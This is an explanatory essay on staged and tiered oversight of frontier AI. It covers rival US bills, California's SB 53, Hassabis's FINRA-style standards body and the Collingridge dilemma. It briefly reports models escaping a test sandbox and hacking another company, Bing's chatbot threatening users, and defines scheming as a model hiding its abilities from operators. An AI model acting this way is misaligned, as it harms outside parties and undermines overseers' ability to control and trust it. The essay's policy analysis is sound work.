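# Staged and tiered governance of advanced AI: whether oversight agencies should come before binding rules

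## What staged and tiered governance mean

Staged governance of artificial intelligence is oversight whose powers grow over time in a planned order. A government might begin by studying the technology, then require companies to disclose what they are building, and set binding safety standards only after that. Tiered governance places different duties on different developers at the same time, usually with the strictest duties for the largest companies or those developing the most capable models. Both mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

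Some people who favour oversight want an oversight agency, a public body that watches AI development, to spend time learning before anyone writes binding rules. Others think the rules are overdue. In early December 2026 the US Congress had three rival bills to consider: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator inside the Commerce Department, but they differ over what it could do.

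### The powers an oversight body can hold

The weakest power is to study and publish. A body with only this power can do research, ask companies for help and tell the public what it finds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests models and reports on them but is not a regulator. Some study powers carry legal force. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that the US Federal Trade Commission can obtain nonpublic information for a broad industry study even when it has no enforcement case in mind.

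Compulsory disclosure goes a step further by legally requiring developers to report specified information. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws of this type, which cover transparency, safety frameworks (companies' written plans for handling dangerous capabilities) and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A pure duty to disclose does not regulate the underlying conduct, so a company that accurately reports a weak safeguard has complied.

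With access for testing, officials can check a developer's claims themselves by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may voluntarily give the US government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, as the law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

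A substantive standard sets how safe a model or practice must be and is backed by a penalty. The SAFE AI Act would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, to require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" over AI development. Penalties can be mild or severe. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists public naming of the offender, fines and exclusion from the market.

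Licensing forbids an activity until a public authority approves it, whereas penalties apply after a breach. The MONITOR Act would require such approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Licences can also cover development. Anderljung and colleagues want this because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies already use unreleased models internally. As a precedent, they cite experimental aircraft, which need a special US certificate even for test flights.

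The strongest power is to halt a model, including one the public already uses. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.

This ranking is only a rough guide, since a government can hold a strong power while lacking weaker ones. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards, yet it would let the government block a dangerous model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill's July version, described it as "a visibility bill at heart" with an emergency power attached. In practice, though, the stronger powers depend on the weaker ones. An agency that cannot find out what a model does has little basis for halting it or defending that decision in court.

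### An early blueprint

*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed an order of steps before most of the current laws existed. Its 24 listed authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim. The paper proposed three building blocks: a process for developing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply.

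The paper treated some of the three as more urgent than others. Governments could immediately encourage standards and consider improving visibility, first through voluntary disclosure and then through mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. Self-regulation would help to build the institutions that formal regulation needs, but the authors doubted that it would be enough. The next step up was a supervisory authority that could impose penalties, followed by licensing, which they reserved for activities where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

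Anderljung and colleagues hesitated to start with strong measures because they thought understanding of the technology was immature, so early rules could lock in mistakes and burden the safety research they were meant to help. They also worried that a regulator without enough expert staff would know much less than the companies it oversees and might come to adopt their views, a failure known as regulatory capture. In 2023 they judged that the models then in use did not appear to have the dangerous capabilities they had in mind, and that licensing might therefore be excessive. That judgement could become outdated as models improved, but the paper did not say who would declare that it had.

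### How staging and tiering combine

Suppose a country passes a law that divides AI developers into two classes. A developer is "large" if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute), and every other developer of general-purpose models is "small". The invented law assigns these duties:

| | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 | Once a model passes a set danger test |
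|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Report serious incidents | Also give the agency 30 days' access before each release | Also meet the agency's safety standards or pay fines |
| Small developers | None | Report serious incidents | Also publish a safety framework |

Each row shows staging, since the same company's duties grow over time, and each column shows tiering, since two companies have different duties on the same day. A developer's duties can therefore change because the regime enters a later stage or, independently, because the developer trains a bigger model and moves into the upper tier.

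A law can have one feature without the other. California's and New York's laws are tiered because they distinguish a "frontier developer" from a "large frontier developer", partly by revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A law that phased in the same duties for everyone over five years would be staged but not tiered.

Tiers can also apply to models instead of companies. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four grades of assessed risk, from models that need no extra restriction to models that nobody should deploy. Developers would closely monitor models between these extremes whose risks remained uncertain, for perhaps 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerged, the model could move to the lowest grade, so a tiered scheme may include a small element of staging.

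### What a staged plan has to specify

Any staged plan must specify what the first body may do, what triggers the next stage, and who decides when to move to it.

Proposals to "learn first" differ widely in how much power they give government. A research institute may see only what companies choose to share. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, also wants government to build expertise and hold off on rigid rules, but he would give it much stronger powers from the start. His model is bank supervision, which combines wide powers to gather information with discretion to act on it. The legislature would forbid certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors could then read internal documents, interview staff and sit in on meetings. They would begin by spreading good practice among companies,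 but if they found serious risks they could delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

A trigger is the condition that brings the next duty or power into force. It can be a date, a measured capability or somebody's judgement. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues regard the 18-month wait as the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is moving. Trump's June order uses a measured capability. It tells officials to build a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Wills's scheme relies on judgement, with oversight expanding if serious risks or evidence of wrongdoing emerge. A date can arrive before the agency is ready, a capability trigger is only as reliable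 as its test, and a judgement is easy to postpone.

Someone must also decide when to move to the next stage. If that takes a new law, the second stage requires another political fight, and companies will have had years to prepare for it. An agency can act faster, but Wills concedes that supervisors may defer to an industry that pays far better than government does, or use their discretion arbitrarily. A plan that leaves out the trigger or the decision-maker is a commitment only to its first stage.

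### Four legal instruments

A government can put any of these steps into a statute, an agency rule, an executive order or a voluntary commitment. The choice affects how binding the step is and how easily a later government can undo it.

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It can place duties on private companies, set penalties and create an agency, and it stays in force until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Statutes are slow to pass and rarely settle every detail. California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025, and a year later the state still had choices to make about how to implement it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect those choices to matter well beyond California.

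Agencies fill in the details of statutes by making rules. In the United States, an agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final rule, which binds companies and which courts can review. The agency generally has to repeat this procedure to withdraw the rule. It can also issue guidance, which is quicker but not binding. Two Supreme Court decisions have narrowed agencies' room to make rules. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) required clear authority from Congress on questions of vast economic and political significance, and *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The AI Now Institute therefore advises that any law creating an AI agency should expressly delegate the powers it will need. This matters greatly for staging because a US agency cannot count on growing into powers that its founding statute left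 vague.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can set officials to work at once, but it can bind companies only if existing law authorizes it, and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did with President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Administrative action under existing statutes can have severe effects and still be short-lived. The export controls on Anthropic's models took effect on June 12, and the Commerce Department had lifted them by June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

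A voluntary commitment carries no legal penalty for breaking it, and companies can make or abandon one quickly. In September 2026, technology executives joined Trump to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). In a letter to Senate leaders that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups objected that recent voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory standards and independent audits.

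However, a measure's legal form can be a poor guide to its practical force. The June order expressly did not authorise any mandatory licence, but the export controls followed ten days later. On June 26 OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group at the government's request, and in July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI did wait for the government before a full release. The think tank infers that it waited for fear of being treated as Anthropic was, but OpenAI described the step as part of its ongoing engagement with the government.

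### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the argument over order restates a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know what the harms will be and can still change the technology, and that these two conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, nobody knows enough to justify control, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). In his example, the car's design was easy to change in 1908, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage decades later, whole economies had grown up around the car.

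Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and undo cheaply. Staged governance clearly fits this advice, but Croy found a gap in it. Keeping options open costs money, and if the future is as unpredictable as Collingridge believed, nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth paying for. Croy thought that knowledge comes by degrees, so people's understanding of most technologies falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late.

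History also counts against the bleakest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to decades of success in managing pollution and the dangers of civil aviation. Regulators did well where a new technology caused harm in familiar ways, or where engineers could build precaution into a small number of facilities. They struggled with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks closer to the technologies they struggled with, although frontier development is concentrated in a handful of companies, which gives governments a point of control that diffuse technologies usually lack.

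People who worry more about poorly informed rules than late ones tend to want study or disclosure to come first. Those who fear AI companies will soon be too entrenched to regulate want binding powers now. Others would leave oversight to existing regulators, which already have authority over many specific uses of AI.

| Position | What it would do first | What it leaves for later | Example of the first step |
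|---|---|---|---|
| Study first | Have a public body research models and publish | Legal duties on developers | UK AI Security Institute |
| Disclosure first | Require reports on safety practices and incidents | Standards for how safe a model must be | California's SB 53 |
| Voluntary review first | Invite developers to submit models before release | Making the review compulsory | The June 2026 executive order |
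| Binding rules first | Give government power to set standards or grant licences | Technical detail, through rulemaking | SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act |
| No new agency | Apply existing law through existing regulators | A dedicated AI body, perhaps permanently | Federal Trade Commission action against deceptive uses of AI |

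## The case for gathering evidence first

People who hold this position think governments know too little about frontier AI to write good safety standards, so the first task of oversight is to learn. Some want a public agency to study the technology, while others want a law that makes companies disclose what they know.

### An agency that studies

Elon Musk put an early version of the idea to US state governors at their July 2017 meeting in Rhode Island. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he told them that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests, and many years pass. He thought this would be too late for AI. GeekWire reported that he wanted the federal government to create a regulatory agency straight away and have it quickly "gain insight" into the threat.

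Musk explained his position more carefully a few weeks later, on a Tesla earnings call. He argued that government should at least have insight into anything that puts the public at risk, and said "that insight is different from oversight". Officials should find out what is going on, he said, "and then decide what rules are appropriate to ensure public safety" (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). He added that he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI.

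Musk left open whether companies would have to cooperate with the agency and how long the learning should last. His remarks to the governors also implied a far stronger agency. He argued that companies have to race because their rivals will crush any that hold back, so regulators must make all of them pause until it is safe to proceed. An agency that could only gather information could not impose that pause. His proposal therefore makes sense only as the first stage of a longer plan, the rest of which he did not describe.

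*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, then at the University of Cambridge and Anthropic respectively, set out in detail what a body of this kind would do. Whittlestone and Clark complained that governments learned about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to build a system that would supply information about AI as steadily as officials receive inflation figures.

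Their plan distinguishes measurement from monitoring. Measurement means gathering information that reduces uncertainty about a particular question, such as how well a system performs a task. Monitoring means repeating the measurement over time so that officials notice changes. Both would apply to products already on the market and to research that might lead to new ones. Their example for products was a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. They wanted such tests to run continuously. For research, officials would follow scores on public benchmarks, count papers, and estimate from published work how much computing power each advance needed. The plan treats large uses of computing power as an early warning, because language models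 trained with more of it tended to have more potential for both benefit and harm.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted government to set the questions and keep the core data itself, partly so that it would come to employ people who understand the technology. They warned that a government might fund a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions, and that the body would then produce figures nobody uses. To avoid this, they suggested starting with small pilot projects that each meet a known policy need, for example a national record of harms from AI, or a tally of who controls the computing power, data and skilled staff that AI development needs.

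The plan's biggest limitation, stated in a footnote, is that governments would look only at what a company's ordinary customers can see, with no privileged access to internal information. This restriction was more workable when developers published more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the code, models and methods behind most leading systems were broadly available before 2020, and that companies have since become much more selective about what they release. Governments with only a customer's access would also learn nothing about models that a company uses internally before release. The UK AI Security Institute gets a closer look at some models, but only because their developers agree to it.

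Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not build such a system, the gap in knowledge between companies and officials would widen, new products would take officials by surprise, and the result would be "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The Commerce Department's short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models look a little like this, but they are only one case, and they came from an executive decision, not a new law.

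In June 2023, Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo introduced the *National AI Commission Act* (2023), which proposed a temporary commission to study how to regulate AI. It would have 20 members, with ten appointees from each party. They would come from computer science, civil society, industry and government, with no majority from any one background. Within six months of their appointment, the members would deliver an interim report with proposals for anything urgent. A final report six months later would recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework", and a follow-up report a year after that would correct it. If Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the final report would have been due by August 2024.

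The sponsors deliberately left open whether a new agency or existing ones should regulate AI. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies, Lieu said there were many ways to enforce an AI law and the commission's job was to recommend one. The bill also stated that Congress could legislate before the reports arrived, which partly answers the worry that a study is an excuse to wait.

But the commission would have had little power to gather evidence. The bill required federal agencies, but not companies, to give it information, and it did not let the commission issue subpoenas. If the commission could not get documents or testimony, it had to notify the relevant committees of Congress and the appropriate investigative authorities. The bill never advanced past its introduction, according to the tracker on AIP's *National AI Commission Act* page.

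Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted to make companies take part. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for systems that used more than 10^26 operations in training. Developers would have to participate as soon as they took steps to start a training run. On request, they would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's output). Nobody could release such a system without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

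Government testers would attack the models with the skill of a sophisticated adversary and estimate how likely each one was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill defines that term broadly to include loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. Failed attempts count too. The definition also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market, which is much harder to test for in a laboratory.

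The department would have 360 days from enactment to recommend a permanent regime to Congress, including standards, certification and licensing. If it took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing on which to base its recommendations. It would then update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would also have to develop options, "including potential nationalization", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

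Despite its heavy fines, the bill sets no safety standard. A developer has to submit its model for testing, but if the tests go badly, it receives a report about the risks and can still release the model. Hawley and Blumenthal were willing to use severe penalties to obtain evidence while leaving the choice of rules to a later Congress. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* page, the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced and had not advanced by June 2026.

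### Disclosure as a legal duty

California adopted its disclosure law after its governor rejected a stronger bill. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Newsom objected that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and summed up their principles as "trust but verify". In July 2025 Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on September 29, the same day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

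Ziosi and colleagues explain the reasoning behind SB 53 in a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement the law. They say policymakers face an evidence dilemma, because responding to AI too early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. This is close to Collingridge's problem, except that SB 53's supporters think a statute can reduce policymakers' ignorance. The law relies on companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them. Public bodies are then supposed to check the companies' claims. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described this as "evidence-generating" transparency.

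Some people who think governments will need much stronger powers also want early disclosure. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. It argues that they can use that ability well only if they know when to act, so it calls for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Without such reporting, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

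The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
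|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
| Each new model | Publish its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No extra duty |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months |
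| Employees | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel for reports |

Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

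California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, protect model weights and decide whether to release a model. The law does not prescribe what they must decide, but the state can penalise a developer for failing to follow its own framework. SB 53 is therefore somewhat stronger than a pure disclosure law, because it turns a company's published promises into legal obligations. The company can still weaken those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

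The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report incidents.

Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review them and may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary every year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must also advise the legislature each year, starting by the same date, on whether the definitions still fit the technology. SB 53 gives none of these bodies the power to inspect a company or test its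 models, so the state receives more information than it can verify.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same basic design and compute threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both give companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They also require large developers to keep current ownership and business information on file with the state. New York lets officials write further rules under the law, while Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits. Of these differences, the Illinois audits do the most to strengthen the "verify" part, because someone other than the developer has to examine its safety practices.

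### What the first year showed

The approach spread quickly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, reflected in the three state laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The laws may have been easy to copy partly because they required little that was new. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, much of SB 53 puts into law what the major companies already claimed to do. The legislature also recognized this, but justified the law by finding that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough.

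The law has already missed one important piece of evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company (Fortune, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company* adds that the New York and Illinois laws would not have required a report either.

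The gap comes from how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a death or injury after a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Outside that fourth category, nobody has to tell the state when a model does something alarming but hurts no one. This is a serious weakness in a law meant to gather evidence, because a government would hope to learn about a danger from near misses before it kills people. Lawmakers could fix it without setting any safety standard. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill counts loss of control as an incident even if it does no damage, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, also drops the requirement of actual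 harm.

Wiener went further and told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in choosing the narrower SB 53 over SB 1047. The incident shows that SB 53 required too little information, but it is weaker evidence that California needed safety standards in 2024.

Checking companies' claims is the other weak point. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough". Whistleblowers may help less than the law's supporters hoped, because late amendments narrowed the group it protects, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The new protections cover only employees whose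 job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who stumbled on a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

It is too early to judge how much useful information SB 53 has produced, because the state's first summary of incidents is not due until 2027. But Ziosi and colleagues think the risks have become clearer. In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that had been hypothetical until then. The July incident became public through the companies' own announcements, however, so at least some of what governments learned that year was not due to the law.

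The Carnegie study supports the "trust but verify" approach and calls SB 53 a critical first step, but it also identifies substantial unfinished work. California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. It also has to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities advance much too fast for annual reviews to keep up.

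### Whether asking for evidence delays action

Casper and colleagues make the main case against putting evidence first. They accept that policy needs evidence, but they think that demanding a great deal of it before government acts can make it harder to obtain. Their examples of such demands include Newsom's veto and an open letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047 because there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new kinds of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

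Companies have used this argument before. Casper and colleagues describe a "deny and delay" strategy in the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which industries paid for biased research and then insisted that the science was too uncertain to justify action. They print the 2024 letter beside a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages sound alike, but people can use the same words honestly or dishonestly, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. They also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a well-known 2024 article in this debate, did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect.

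A stronger part of their argument is that companies hold the evidence and may not share it. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to threaten users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies also have legal reasons to avoid writing things down. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers' advice that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later count against the company in court, and they cite a US case, *Grimshaw v. Ford*, as an example of companies losing because they had discussed risks internally. If nobody has to record dangers, a government that waits for evidence may wait a long time, and the lack of records will make the technology look safe.

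Past experience can also mislead when the feared event has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and the authors think that record helped engineers discount the warnings.

Supporters of disclosure laws can accept nearly all of this, because Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their paper distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is the reason to have process rules.

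They list 15 measures that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which risks matter most, including registration of models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In February 2025 they counted only one, a government AI institute, as fully in place in the United States. SB 53 has since added several in California, but not registration, a general duty to document computing resources, or compulsory outside assessments.

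Casper and colleagues also answer two objections. Some opponents complain that 15 sets of duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork costs much less than substantive rules and that the leading companies had already promised to do the hardest parts. Other opponents fear that information from these measures would lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues agree that it might, but only if the information persuaded policymakers, and they see no good reason to keep a democracy from learning about the products it uses. Their answer on cost is more convincing for large companies than for small ones, which is one reason SB 53 puts most of its duties on developers with high revenue.

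California's history gives some support to both sides. Newsom's demand for evidence delayed legislation by a year and ended in a weaker law, much as Casper and colleagues would have feared. But it also produced the report that led to SB 53, and without a law like it the state would have no right to demand information.

The reply is weaker against people who want safety standards now, because better reporting does not determine when a government has learned enough. SB 53 calls for yearly summaries and a yearly review of definitions, but it does not specify what finding would justify a standard. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes closer by setting a fixed date for a recommendation, though Congress could ignore it.

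## The case for voluntary review that later becomes compulsory

Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory at once and set the standards later. Under a different plan, companies would at first submit their models for testing voluntarily. Passing the tests would become a condition of release once the testers had shown that their methods work.

### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version of this plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July 2026. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably only a few years away, and that companies and countries are racing to develop the technology faster than anyone is coming to understand it. He wants the United States to set up a Frontier AI Standards Body.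 Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

To decide which models to cover, the body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most startups and universities, would be exempt. Unlike the compute threshold in California's law, this test could cover a powerful model trained with little compute, but a developer wouldn't know whether its model was covered until someone had run the benchmarks.

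Developers would then voluntarily share each frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would measure its abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was at stake. They would also look for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Some checks would cover good practice, such as watermarking AI-generated images and writing out the model's reasoning in text people can follow. Companies would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret from the companies, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months.

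In the final step, "once the assessment protocol is shown to be effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass the assessment before its developer could release it in the US market, which would be a form of licensing. Hassabis adds that the body could become stricter if necessary, and could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

The essay's 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before launch would still have taken part. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis’ FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the period as at least 30 days, which would guarantee testers more time.

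Other technology leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to be working before the end of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about the order of steps and wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

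Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests work, or on what evidence. A voluntary stage would provide limited evidence, because testers would see only the models that developers chose to share. They could learn whether their tests detect dangers in those models, but they would learn little about dealing with the developers a government needs to compel, those that refuse to take part or dispute a bad result.

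### The model from Wall Street

The body Hassabis proposes would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. A public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that representatives of the public must outnumber those of the industry on FINRA's board.

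FINRA is a better precedent for the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan than for the voluntary one. A firm that sells securities to the US public generally has to join FINRA and follow its rules. FINRA's predecessor did begin with voluntary membership in 1939, but Congress did not make membership compulsory for nearly all such firms until 1983. The SEC, created in 1934, also had legal powers over brokers before FINRA's predecessor existed. Hassabis asks for federal oversight but does not name an agency to fill the SEC's role.

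Even so, according to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that White House officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

### How federal policy moved back and forth

The federal government has already tried going from voluntary promises to legal duties. In July 2023 leading AI companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration, which announced that it would also prepare an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The order, issued that October, used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results. The legislation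 never passed. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025 (CGTN, 2026), ending the reporting duty after about 15 months.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 could have been much stronger. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web, but the White House dropped it in May amid an internal dispute over how far to regulate. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, replaced mandatory testing with the voluntary 30-day review. The review period ends when a model goes to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together, so it may end well before the public gets access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based only on their cyber capabilities. Hassabis's tests would also cover biological threats and deception.

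Officials had 60 days to design the review. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House said on August 3 it had met the deadline but would not reveal the framework's contents. Major developers and some smaller ones discussed it at the White House the next day. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The secrecy is a particular problem for anyone who wants voluntary review to become law once it works, because outsiders cannot judge whether it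 works.

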